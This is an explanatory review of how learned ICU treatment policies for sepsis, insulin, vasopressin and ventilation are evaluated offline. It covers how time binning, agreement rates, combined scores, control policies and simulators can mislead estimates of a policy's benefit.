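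Frost and colleagues measured how often a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it would fall in the same time window. Among 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving continuous insulin infusions, they found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. With 1-hour windows, over 70% of these pairs fell within a single window, and the share rose as the windows got wider.

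Narrower windows help so little because the delays are short. If the timing of staff actions is unrelated to the window boundaries, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart fall in the same 1-hour window about 77% of the time (1 − 14/60) and in the same 4-hour window about 94% of the time. The 70% figure overstates the harm, though. Glucose that has been high for hours is also high in the preceding window, so the shifted state may still reflect fairly well why staff raised the insulin. The log is most misleading after sudden changes, when treatment decisions also matter most.

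Averaging a high and a low reading from the same window can give a normal value, so neither episode appears in the log. Averaging also replaces several changes of rate with a single rate that nobody chose.

### A simulated trial of resampling

Records alone can't show how much this distortion matters, so Frost and colleagues ran a trial on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a 30-patient version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test.

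The simulator updates a patient's glucose every 10 minutes, and the policy sets the insulin infusion rate. Each run lasts up to 48 hours but ends early, with a large penalty, if glucose becomes dangerously low or high. The researchers made the gaps between decisions vary at random from 10 minutes to two hours. They trained a program by trial and error to act as the clinician, and stopped at a version that reached about 70–80% of its best performance so that learned policies had room to improve on it.

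This simulated clinician generated 10 million recorded steps, from which the researchers built several datasets. One kept each decision with its true duration. An interpolated dataset recorded a decision every 10 minutes, even when the clinician had left the rate unchanged. Two binned datasets averaged the data over 2-hour and 4-hour windows, with the state taken from the preceding window. The researchers trained three algorithms on each dataset, 50 times each, and ran the resulting policies on the test patients. One algorithm imitated the clinician, and the other two (implicit and conservative Q-learning) were designed to improve on the clinician's decisions.

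To use the true durations, the two Q-learning algorithms need a small change to their training target. If a decision at one moment lasts for Δt steps, the target becomes

y = r + γ^Δt V̂(s′)

where r is the discounted reward collected over those steps, s′ is the state at the next decision and V̂ is its estimated value. With regular steps, Δt is always 1 and the formula is the usual one. Researchers call a process with variable gaps between decisions a semi-Markov decision process.

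| Training data | Result on simulated patients, against the simulated clinician | Fitted Q evaluation on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| True durations | Both Q-learning policies clearly better | Close to the true result |
| Interpolated, every 10 minutes | Modest gain for implicit Q-learning, none for the others | Close to the true result |
| 2-hour windows | No gain | 1.5 to 3 times too high |
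| 4-hour windows | All three worse | 1.5 to 3 times too high |

Policies learned from data binned into 4-hour windows scored up to 60% lower than those learned from the unprocessed data. FQE still predicted large improvements for policies that only matched the simulated clinician or did worse. Based on these estimates, a developer with only the binned records would have had good reason to propose a trial of a policy that made glucose control worse.

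The test also distinguishes poor policies from inaccurate evaluation. Policies trained on interpolated data mostly failed to improve on the clinician, and FQE estimated their results fairly accurately. Frost and colleagues think training led these policies to choose rates as if the dose could be corrected every 10 minutes, when a rate could stay in place for two hours. The interpolated data still contain the real glucose readings in their original order, which the binned data do not.

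Binning the data also made the learned policies perform worse in a navigation game, in which a program has to cross a small grid to a goal without touching lava. The researchers binned the game data by dropping every second time step, and only the policies trained on unprocessed data beat the program that had generated the data. They did not run FQE on the game, so the evidence that evaluation does not detect this drop in performance comes only from the diabetes simulator.

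The effect may be smaller in a real intensive care unit. The simulated clinician waited a random time between decisions whether the patient was stable or deteriorating, and the state had only a few measurements, so averaging removed much of the available information. In an earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) add that they had not shown the same result in a clinical setting with discrete dose levels, such as the 25-action sepsis grid. They also left out importance sampling, which works poorly with continuous doses. However, the simulated clinician acted only on measurements that the unprocessed dataset contained, so the error came from the binning and cannot be explained by hidden reasons for treatment.

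### One-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps

Sun and Tang prepared the same 18,377 real sepsis stays from MIMIC-III with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and learned policies from each version. An 80-hour stay has 80, 40, 20 or 10 decisions, depending on the step. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length, so level 3 always means the same hourly rate.

They then tested each policy on records prepared with each step size, which required converting its recommendations to match. An 8-hour policy tested on 1-hour records repeats each recommendation for eight steps. A 1-hour policy tested on 4-hour records receives a new state only every four hours, so its first recommendation is used for the whole window, and the test cannot measure any benefit from reacting quickly.

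The table gives the estimated value from a weighted form of importance sampling, with the effective sample size in brackets. Values are percentages of patients who survive, and the clinicians' value is 94.1. Sun and Tang chose the best candidate separately for each cell, so the policy can differ across a row.

| Policy learned with | Tested on 1-hour records | 2-hour | 4-hour | 8-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
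| 1-hour steps | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2-hour steps | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4-hour steps | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8-hour steps | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Policies learned with the conventional 4-hour steps look as if they would prevent more than half of all deaths when evaluated on 1-hour records, but look worse than clinicians on 2-hour records of the same patients. The effective sample size falls steeply as the steps get shorter and the number of decisions grows, and the highest value in the table comes from the smallest effective sample.

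Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned with 1-hour and 2-hour steps performed best and most consistently, but the evidence is thin. In 15 of the 16 cells, the confidence interval includes the clinicians' value, and in the other, its lower end is 94.12, just above the clinicians' 94.09. The ranking also changed when they used a neural network instead of nearest neighbours to model clinicians' choices during training. Of the 32 importance sampling and FQE estimates for policies trained this way, 12 fell below the clinicians' value, compared with seven of 32 for the nearest-neighbour version.

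On the coarser records, FQE gave all four nearest-neighbour policies the same estimate regardless of step size, 95.30 on 4-hour records and 96.66 on 8-hour records. The researchers take this as a sign that the policies behave alike after translation. That is plausible for the 4-hour records, where the importance sampling estimates are also close.

The comparison covers only stays that lasted at least one full step at every step size, so it leaves out patients who died or were discharged within eight hours. It still shows that the choice of step size can change an estimate by several points, which is more than the gain most sepsis papers report. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset paper on insulin treatment in intensive care, finds that different assumptions about timing can produce different learned policies from the same patients.

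### Errors that training and test data share

An off-policy estimate measures a policy's value in the process that the prepared records describe. If the preparation makes a drop in blood pressure look like a consequence of treatment, the algorithm learns to act on that false relationship, and the evaluation counts this in the policy's favor because it is fitted to records with the same error. Holding back a test set doesn't help, since researchers normally group all the patients' records into time steps before splitting them. Testing on another hospital's patients doesn't help either if the researchers prepare those records in the same way. The AI Clinician study used 4-hour steps for both MIMIC-III and the larger American database on which it tested the policy.

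Larger databases don't solve the problem either. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove this for policies with a single decision in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Suppose researchers condense each patient's history before treatment into a simpler record. They can then be certain of recovering the policy's value only if all patients with the same record also have the same importance weight, π(a | h) / μ(a | h), for each treatment a, where h is the full history.

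For example, suppose one patient's last four blood pressure readings are 74, 72, 72 and 70, and another's are 90, 80, 66 and 52. Both average 72, so their records are identical if only the average is kept. A policy that starts a vasopressor when the latest reading is below 65 would treat only the second patient, so the two should get different weights. Adding more patients recorded this way would not show which of them the policy would have treated.

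The same paper measures this loss on data from HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts that encourage walking. It checks whether the records show if a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, a threshold that a later version of the study used. Minute-by-minute counts gave a clear answer at all 6,590 time points. When the counts were grouped into blocks, the answer was uncertain at 6.4% to 6.9% of time points for 5-minute blocks and 33% to 51% for 30-minute blocks, depending on where the blocks began. Adding the 40-minute total to the grouped counts removed all the uncertainty.

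If a policy depends on the latest or lowest blood pressure, researchers can store that value at each treatment decision, alongside the window's average, instead of keeping every reading. Frost and colleagues go further and recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions for both training and evaluation. Researchers who bin the training data can still test the policy on records prepared differently, as Sun and Tang did. A large change in the estimate shows that it depends on how the records were prepared. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that the preparation is sound, because 1-hour and 4-hour windows can both make a sudden drop in blood pressure appear to come after the drug that treated it.

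## Agreement and estimated benefit reported together

Papers on learned treatment policies often report a match rate and an off-policy estimate together, as if each made up for the other's weakness. The match rate doesn't measure outcomes, but it can show when a policy differs a lot from clinicians' decisions, which makes the off-policy estimate unreliable.

Reporting both figures also lets readers check whether the estimated benefit is plausible. By the performance difference identity, all of a policy's gain comes from decisions where it departs from clinicians, so dividing the estimated gain by the average number of departures per patient gives the average benefit each departure must have. On the hospital log, policy B (high dose for severe patients only) departs from clinicians on 12% of patients and lowers mortality by 0.4 percentage points, or 3.3 points per departure, which is believable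 for a change of dose.

Suppose again that the hospital did not record severity. Policy A (low dose for all) departs from clinicians' decisions for 24% of patients, and its estimated mortality is 7.4%, against 12.4% under clinicians. For that estimate to be right, giving those patients less of the same drug would have to lower their risk of death by an average of 21 percentage points. A reader who sees both the rate of disagreement and the estimated benefit can tell that something is wrong, while a 5-point gain reported alone might seem plausible.

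### Four combinations

A policy's estimated outcome can be good or poor whether its match rate is high or low. The log contains an example of each of the four combinations. Mortality under clinicians is 12.4% in all four.

| Policy and log | Match rate | Estimated mortality | True mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, severity recorded | 88% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| A, severity not recorded | 76% | 7.4% | 14.0% |
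| A, severity recorded | 76% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| C (high dose for all), severity recorded | 24% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| C, severity not recorded | 24% | 28.3% | 12.0% |

Developers hope to see high agreement together with a high estimated value. A policy like B, which improves a few decisions and leaves the rest alone, can produce this result, but so can policy A when severity is missing from the log. In that log, both measures rank A above C, though A causes deaths and C prevents some. Both favour A because clinicians gave the low dose mainly to mildly ill patients, who are the most numerous and the least likely to die.

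A policy can also agree with clinicians by copying decisions it should not. For example, clinicians stop vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), learned policies can copy this withdrawal, and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does not detect it. The paper instead tests policies by altering patients' recorded measurements and checking whether the doses change as sepsis guidelines would require.

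High agreement without a gain usually means the policy nearly copies current care. It can also mean that the policy's few departures do harm, as A's do when the log includes severity, or that they are too few for the data to show any effect. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compares three policies, one of which copies clinicians fairly accurately while another departs from them systematically. The confidence intervals of their estimated values overlap, so the records do not show whether those departures matter.

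Low agreement with a high value can come from a policy like C, most of whose departures from clinicians' choices make no difference. In real data it is more often a reason to doubt the estimate, which then depends on treatments that clinicians seldom gave. VentAI, a ventilation policy described in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, had an estimated value of 83.3 on one database and 84.1 on a second, against 51.1 for clinicians. It changed ventilator settings more often than clinicians did and chose small breath volumes about three times as often. The second database is weak support for such a large gain because the analysis used the same 4-hour steps and the same kind of estimate.

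A policy can be good even if it has low agreement with clinicians and a low estimated value. When the log omits severity, policy C appears to more than double mortality, although it would prevent four deaths per 1,000 patients. A developer would discard it and could not use that log to correct the mistake.

### Why the two measures are not independent

Researchers calculate agreement and estimated value from the same patients, using the same description of each patient's state and the same time steps. An error in preparing the records, such as a 4-hour average that hides a drop in blood pressure, therefore distorts both. Most estimators also depend on a model of the clinicians' policy, and researchers may use the same model to soften the learned policy, restrict it, or measure how far it is from practice.

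Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, kept a sepsis policy close to clinicians by penalising divergence from them. Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's value at 9.18 and the clinicians' at 8.60, a gain of 0.58. FQE estimated 18.42 and 17.76, a gain of 0.66. These similar gains may not confirm each other, because if the reward scale is the same, the two estimates for clinicians differ by about 9 points, some fourteen times the larger gain.

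Agreement also limits the gain that a policy can have. Researchers can raise agreement by blending a policy π with the clinicians' policy μ:

π_λ(a | s) = (1 − λ) μ(a | s) + λ π(a | s)

where λ is the share of the learned policy in the blend. The table blends policy C with the clinicians on the full log. Agreement here is the average probability that the blend gives the dose the patient received.

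| Share of policy C (λ) | Agreement | Effective sample size | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 121 | 4 |
| 50% | 52% | 356 | 2 |
| 25% | 65% | 688 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 932 | 0.4 |
| 0% | 79% | 1,000 | 0 |

The blended policy looks much better supported, but the evidence that it beats clinicians is no stronger. With one decision per patient, the importance weight under the blend is 1 + λ(w − 1), where w is the weight under the unblended policy. The estimated gain over clinicians is then

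(1/n) Σᵢ λ (wᵢ − 1) Gᵢ

which is λ times the gain estimated for the unblended policy. Its standard error also shrinks by the factor λ, so the ratio of the gain to its error stays the same. Blending does help in long stays, where the unblended weights may concentrate on one or two patients, but the remaining gain may be too small to matter.

### Policies restricted to treatments that clinicians gave

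Many developers, including those of the AI Clinician, limit which treatments a policy may recommend. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds its candidate policies from a model of clinicians' choices. It fits the model on one set of patients and estimates the policies' values on another. It also uses only the first 24 hours of sepsis care, divided into six 4-hour decisions, so fewer weights are multiplied together for each patient.

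Restriction guards against policies that have learned only who died, which can score well on estimated outcome while still agreeing with clinicians on most patients. Suppose an algorithm can tell all 1,000 patients in the log apart, and recommends the dose that each survivor received and the opposite dose for each patient who died. It matches clinicians on the 876 survivors, or 87.6% of patients. The 124 patients who died get zero weight, so weighted importance sampling estimates that nobody would die under the policy.

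A real algorithm can do the same to a lesser extent whenever it can disagree selectively with the care of patients who did badly. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) calls this propensity overfitting and tries to prevent it by limiting the treatments a policy can choose for each patient. On 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, its policies stayed closer to clinicians' decisions than other methods' policies did for patients who started with severe organ failure. Evaluating a policy on new patients also exposes the problem, as long as developers don't use those patients to choose among many policies.

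In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues used just over 6,000 hours of records from 78 children on external oxygenation machines (ECMO). Every hour, the policy could raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls, such as blood flow. The researchers sorted the hours into 100 groups with similar measurements and called a choice "supported" if clinicians had made it at least 5, 10 or 15 times in that group. The policy gives unsupported choices the same probability that clinicians did, and gives the remaining probability to the supported choice with the highest estimated value.

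For example, suppose that in a group of 40 hours, clinicians left the setting alone 30 times, raised it 6 times and lowered it 4 times. With a threshold of 5, the policy keeps the clinicians' 10% rate of lowering. If the model prefers raising, the policy raises the setting 90% of the time, compared with 15% for clinicians. A supported choice can therefore still be a large departure from practice. The six hours in which clinicians raised the setting might also come from one child, which would make them one patient's course rather than six separate observations.

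Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used a different limit for Covid-19 patients on ventilators. Their policy could move airway pressure and oxygen concentration by only one level from the current setting. This limit prevents sudden jumps, but it makes the policy's choices look closer to clinicians' choices in the records than they would be on a ward. In the records, the current setting was always chosen by a clinician, so the policy is never more than one level away from it. On a ward, the policy would start each hour from its own last setting and could move several levels from usual care within a day.

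Limits of this kind make a policy's value easier to estimate, but they don't select for good treatment. On the hospital log, a rule that allows only doses given to at least 15% of similar patients excludes policy C, which gives mildly ill patients a high dose that only 10% of them received. The same rule allows policy A, the only harmful policy of the three, which gives severe patients a low dose that 20% of them received.

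### Scores that combine value and agreement

The ECMO study also combines the two measures in a Balance Score. It first rescales the FQE value and the rate of disagreement with clinicians to run from 0 to 1:

V = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A = (highest disagreement − disagreement) / (highest disagreement − lowest disagreement)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, S = 2VA / (V + A), which is low if either part is low.

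| Policy | FQE value | Disagreement | Balance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |
| Restricted, at least 15 examples | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Restricted, at least 10 examples | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Restricted, at least 5 examples | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |

The restricted policies score highest, but the form of the score almost guarantees it. The unrestricted policy has the highest value and the most disagreement, and the imitation policy has the lowest value and the least disagreement. If we use the highest and lowest figures in this table as the limits, each of those two policies gets 0 on one part, so its harmonic mean is 0 and any policy in between scores higher. The paper's limits come from individual controls and subsets of patients, so its scores for the two extremes are above 0, but the score still favors policies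 in between.

The dependence on the weights is easier to see in an ordinary weighted average. The next table uses the same rescaled figures and takes the 5-example version as the restricted policy.

| Weight on estimated value | Imitation | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The restricted policy is the best choice only if the weight on value is between about 42% and 53%. Below that range it is better to copy clinicians, and above it to ignore them. The records cannot determine the right weight.

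The rescaling also makes each policy's score depend on which other policies the researchers included. If they added a very poor policy with a value of −15 and no more disagreement than the unrestricted one, the harmonic mean would become 0.84 for imitation and 0.79 for the restricted policy. Imitation would then overtake the restricted policy, although neither had changed. On the hospital log, policy B scores 1 and policies A and C both score 0, so a policy that prevents as many deaths as B gets the same score as one that causes deaths.

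The value estimates in the Balance Score cover only roughly the first ten hours of courses that averaged 80 hours, because FQE ran for ten rounds with hourly decisions. Most of the neurological injuries that the reward was meant to discourage could occur after that period.

The weights in the reward can also affect which policies look good. Roggeveen and colleagues used a reward that combined short-term changes in gas exchange with final outcomes such as death, and tried six weightings of the two. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions and applied each with and without the limit on setting changes, which gave 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 performed well under the reward they had learned from, but 44% of those performed poorly when evaluated under the other weightings. This is a useful test of whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice, although a policy that passes could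 still score well because of unrecorded severity of illness.

A developer who wants to use agreement can set a minimum for it, as Sun and Tang did for the effective sample size, and then report value and agreement separately for the policies that meet it. This avoids having to decide how to weigh agreement against estimated value.

### Vasopressin timing: OVISS

Noradrenaline is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock, and staff may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays low. OVISS, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it. According to *OVISS*, a review on The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive care research, the researchers learned the policy from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,845 others, including patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. Each hour the policy could start vasopressin or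 wait.

OVISS used weighted importance sampling to estimate that its learned policy would have a higher average reward than a policy trained to copy clinicians. In a separate regression, weighted to adjust for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were lower when clinicians had started vasopressin at the time the policy would have (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

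The second analysis adds to the first because its odds ratio concerns deaths, whereas the reward was only loosely tied to survival. The reward gave 1 point for each hour alive, further points for improvements in measurements such as lactate, and −20 for death. The Bottom Line points out that the hourly and death points alone give a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours the same score as one who dies there after 44. When the researchers gave equal weight to every part of the reward other than death, the method no longer found a policy that earned more reward than clinicians.

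The same bias could still produce both results. The policy tended to start vasopressin earlier than clinicians did, at a noradrenaline dose of 0.2 rather than 0.37 µg per kg per minute, and at lower lactate levels and organ-failure scores. Patients whose care matched the policy were therefore likely to be at an earlier stage of shock when they received the drug. Both analyses can adjust for the recorded measurements, but *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists influences that OVISS did not capture, including the choice of antibiotics, control of the source of infection and the use of other vasopressors.

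The study's E-value is 1.46, or about 1.27 at the weaker end of the confidence interval. An unmeasured factor could easily be that strong in a disease where clinicians give vasopressin to patients who are getting worse.

*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares patients who received vasopressin within three hours with those who stayed on noradrenaline alone. Among 2,415 people with septic shock in MIMIC-IV, the vasopressin group already needed a median vasopressor dose of 0.38 µg per kg per minute at onset, against 0.15 for the noradrenaline group. Unadjusted mortality was 53.8% with vasopressin and 38.1% without. After a doubly robust adjustment for 24 recorded characteristics, adding vasopressin was estimated to change mortality by +1.6 percentage points (interval −7.8 to +5.5). In 568 eICU patients, the estimate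 was +6.4 points (interval −30 to +25).

In this follow-up, the estimated average effect of adding vasopressin early is not clearly different from zero. This doesn't refute OVISS, since the follow-up estimated an average effect, whereas OVISS chose a time for each patient, and the follow-up's intervals are compatible with a moderate benefit. The follow-up also isn't a fully independent test, because OVISS had already used both databases.

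Trials are a better reference. VANISH found no benefit in days free of kidney failure but could not exclude a clinically important effect. A secondary analysis of the VASST trial suggested better survival with vasopressin in less severe shock, but no later trial confirmed this. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) and consider the OVISS result larger than expected. Because death is common in septic shock, the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.90, which lies inside the trials' interval. The trials therefore don't contradict OVISS, but they don't establish a benefit and did not test the OVISS timing rule.

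### Ventilator settings: VentPilot

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings and was trained on patient records and the preferences of intensive care doctors. A team from Seoul, the Mayo Clinic and two New York institutions published it on October 1, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association* (2026), an essay by the intensive care researcher Azra Bihorac, describes the study. The study used data from 3,002 patients for development, 283 from the Seoul hospital for internal testing and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic for external testing.

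In a weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. FQE separately gave VentPilot a higher value than clinicians on the study's reward scale. Reporting ventilator-free days alongside the FQE estimate gives doctors an outcome they understand, since they may not understand the estimate. Including external patients makes it less likely that the association comes from one hospital's habits. The Seoul group was smaller and had the larger difference, as one would expect if chance inflated it.

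Ventilator-free days usually count as zero for a patient who dies. If survivors average 20 such days, a 25-percentage-point gap in mortality would produce a difference of 5 days. Slower recovery would account for part of a 5-day difference, so the mortality gap could be smaller, but a difference this large suggests that patients whose care closely matched the policy were also doing better for other reasons.

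Bihorac, whose group works on these methods, suggests how this could happen. Clinicians may agree with an algorithm more often when patients are easier to manage, and those patients also come off the ventilator sooner. Staff may also choose a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. FQE learns from the same records and has no protection against this error. VentPilot's developers call for clinical evaluation of its safety and effects.

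### Sepsis policies that use language models

Work from late 2026 adds language models to the standard sepsis problem but evaluates the policies in the same way. *ClinSDT* (2026) uses a language model to describe a patient's condition to a second model that chooses treatment. Its recommendations matched clinicians' treatment 47% of the time. Its value estimate comes from a simulation that predicts changes in SAPS-II, a score of illness severity. Over ten decisions, its estimated improvement was 8.75 on MIMIC-III, where the best competing method reached 2.94, but only 0.45 on MIMIC-IV. Both databases come from the same hospital, so the nearly twentyfold difference probably comes more from the data and the simulator than from the treatment.

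Pei and colleagues designed their policy to stay close to clinicians' choices. At each decision, the value model chooses among only eight treatments, drawn from a language model that they trained to copy clinicians. The value model produces two estimates for each treatment, and the policy prefers those whose estimates are close.

With eight candidates, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final policy and the copying model is at most log 8 − 7/8, or 1.2, at each decision, and it adds up over a stay. A total divergence of D reduces n patients to an effective sample of at most about n × e^(−D). Even if the language model copied clinicians perfectly, a policy at the limit would reduce 500 test patients to the equivalent of 150 after one decision and about one after five. The test stays averaged nearly ten decisions, and the effective sample size was 1.9.

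A single source of error could explain why the combination appears to be a cautious policy with a better outcome under both the doubly robust estimator and FQE. If clinicians tended to give a certain dose when they saw unrecorded signs that a patient would recover, the language model would learn to propose that dose and the value model would rank it higher. FQE would also score it highly, and the doubly robust estimate relies on FQE.

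The estimated advantage was largest among the fifth of patients at highest risk of death. Treatment may help these patients most, since they have the most to gain, but an outcome model's errors may also be largest for them.

### Control policies in the same pipeline

Researchers can check how far to trust a policy's agreement and estimated benefit by running the same calculations on policies whose quality they already know. A policy that copies the clinicians should have high agreement and about the same estimated value as recorded care. Random treatment should have low agreement and a lower estimated value. A policy of never treating should have a low estimated value where treatment is known to help, though its agreement may be high if clinicians seldom give the drug.

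Pei and colleagues ran several such controls on the 500 MIMIC-III test patients. The scale again runs from −1 to 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | Effective sample size | Step weights that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as estimated | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| Numerical copy of clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Numerical copy with value model | 0.880 | 0.711 | 1.5 | 48% |
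| Language model with value model | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Value model alone, best treatment | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 | 92% |
| Value model alone, probabilistic | 1.136 | 0.617 | 2.7 | 18% |

The numerical copy is the most informative row because its value should be close to the clinicians'. It is the same kind of network as the model of clinicians' choices, trained on the same task from a different starting point and made slightly more decisive. The doubly robust estimate for the copy is 1.15 lower than the clinicians' value, a difference more than five times the reported gain of 0.214. The FQE estimate differs by only 0.016, so the case for the policy depends mainly on FQE.

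The other controls show that the FQE gain comes from the value model. A numerical model that copies clinicians does at least as well as the language model when the value model chooses among its proposals. The value model alone, choosing from all 25 treatments, gets almost the same FQE score as the full policy, although 92% of its step weights hit the cap. Staying close to clinicians therefore made no visible difference to the estimated benefit. Pei and colleagues accept that the language model does not improve the estimate, and argue that its advantage is that it expresses recommendations in clinical terms.

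At the study's second site, in Beijing, random vasopressor dosing had a doubly robust value of 0.330, the same as the clinicians', with an interval for the difference from −0.063 to 0.060. It is far more likely that blending every policy with the clinicians' had removed most of the differences between them than that random dosing is as good as that of intensive care staff. Because the test could not distinguish clinicians from random treatment, it gives little information about a policy whose estimated gain is 0.058.

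*Position* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms depended on the measure and the set-up of the problem, and random baselines beat the learned policies under some combinations of evaluation method and reward.

The choice of control matters as much as having one. OVISS compared its policy with simple rules, one of which was to start vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose exceeded 0.7 µg per kg per minute. Murray and colleagues object that this would start the drug far later than guidelines suggest, and propose a threshold of 0.25 instead. Few doctors would follow the 0.7 rule, so outperforming it is a low standard.

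A control can also pass when the estimate is badly wrong. If the hospital log does not record severity, a policy that picks each dose at random has an estimated mortality of 17.9%, although its true mortality is 13.0%. This overestimate raises no warning because the random policy is expected to do worse than the clinicians, whose mortality is 12.4%. Giving everyone the low dose does raise a warning, because its apparent saving of 50 lives per 1,000 patients would surprise any doctor who uses the drug.

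A more demanding control would have the same match rate as the learned policy. Researchers could start with the clinicians' most common treatment in each patient group, then replace it in randomly chosen groups with another treatment that clinicians often gave, until the match rate equalled the learned policy's. Repeating this a few hundred times would show the range of estimated gains that random changes produce. If the learned policy's gain lay well within that range, its agreement and estimated value together would be no evidence that the algorithm had found better treatment. A gain well outside the range could still come from unrecorded severity, because an algorithm that learns from outcomes tends to favour the treatments that clinicians give to patients who are likely to survive, and random changes don't have this bias.

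## Checking estimates against known answers, experts and trials

Researchers can use control policies to detect a bad estimate but not to confirm a good one, so they also look for evidence outside the records. They use simulated patients, doctors' opinions about treatments that patients did not receive, experiments in which doctors see a policy's advice and, least often, trials in patients.

### Simulators where the true value is known

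In a simulator, the programmers decide how patients respond to treatment, so researchers can calculate any policy's true value and compare it with an off-policy estimate. Tang and Wiens (2021) did this for sepsis in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their simulated patients has four vital signs and may have diabetes. At each step, the policy chooses one of eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. A patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal, and goes home once all four are normal and treatment has stopped.

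Tang and Wiens generated ten pairs of logs, each log with 10,000 patients who received treatments at random. They learned 96 policies from one log in each pair, varying the size of the neural network and the length of training, and used the other log to estimate the policies' values. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between estimated and true values. It is 1 if the estimates rank the policies correctly and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

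| Estimate | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation with a fitted model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| Value read from the training function | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust estimator ranked the policies less well than FQE or importance sampling, the two methods it combines. The policy it rated highest was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best available, on a scale from −1 to 1.

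The test conditions were unusually favourable. Treatment was random, which gives good overlap and leaves no hidden reasons for treatment, and the log recorded everything that affected the patients. Some of the 96 policies had only one round of training, so many differences in quality were probably large. The test measured only whether the estimates put the policies in the right order. A correct order helps a developer choose among candidates, but a claim that a policy beats clinicians also requires the estimates to compare it correctly with them.

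Later researchers built simulators from real records to make them more realistic. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, created one from MIMIC-III with the usual 25 treatments and warned against using it to guide medical practice. The simulator requires estimates of how patients in each group respond to each treatment, but the records can provide these only for treatments that clinicians gave reasonably often. With a threshold of more than 20 uses, 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of patient group and treatment have enough data. The simulator treats the rest as if they worked like the average of the group's common treatments.

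*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much depends on this assumption. The software also has a second rule, which treats any rarely given treatment as fatal. The table gives survival under each rule, and the highest survival that the records allow if rarely given treatments could be better than the common ones.

| Policy | Averaging rule | Death rule | Highest possible |
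|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| A learned policy without that limit | 80.2% | 70.5% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 78.2% | 41.6% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 78.0% | 0.8% | 99.7% |

Under the default rule, random treatment scores nearly as well as clinicians' care. This is not evidence about sepsis, because random treatment almost always includes rarely given treatments, which the program counts as average.

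In the altered hospital log, where clinicians gave all 200 severe patients the high dose, the two rules set limits on mortality under policy A (low dose for all). Mortality would be 24.0% if all severe patients would die on the low dose, and 12.0% if they would do as well as on the high dose. The true figure, 14.0%, lies between these limits. Without the assumption that the low dose is no better than the high dose, the lower limit falls to 4.0%, because all the severe patients might survive.

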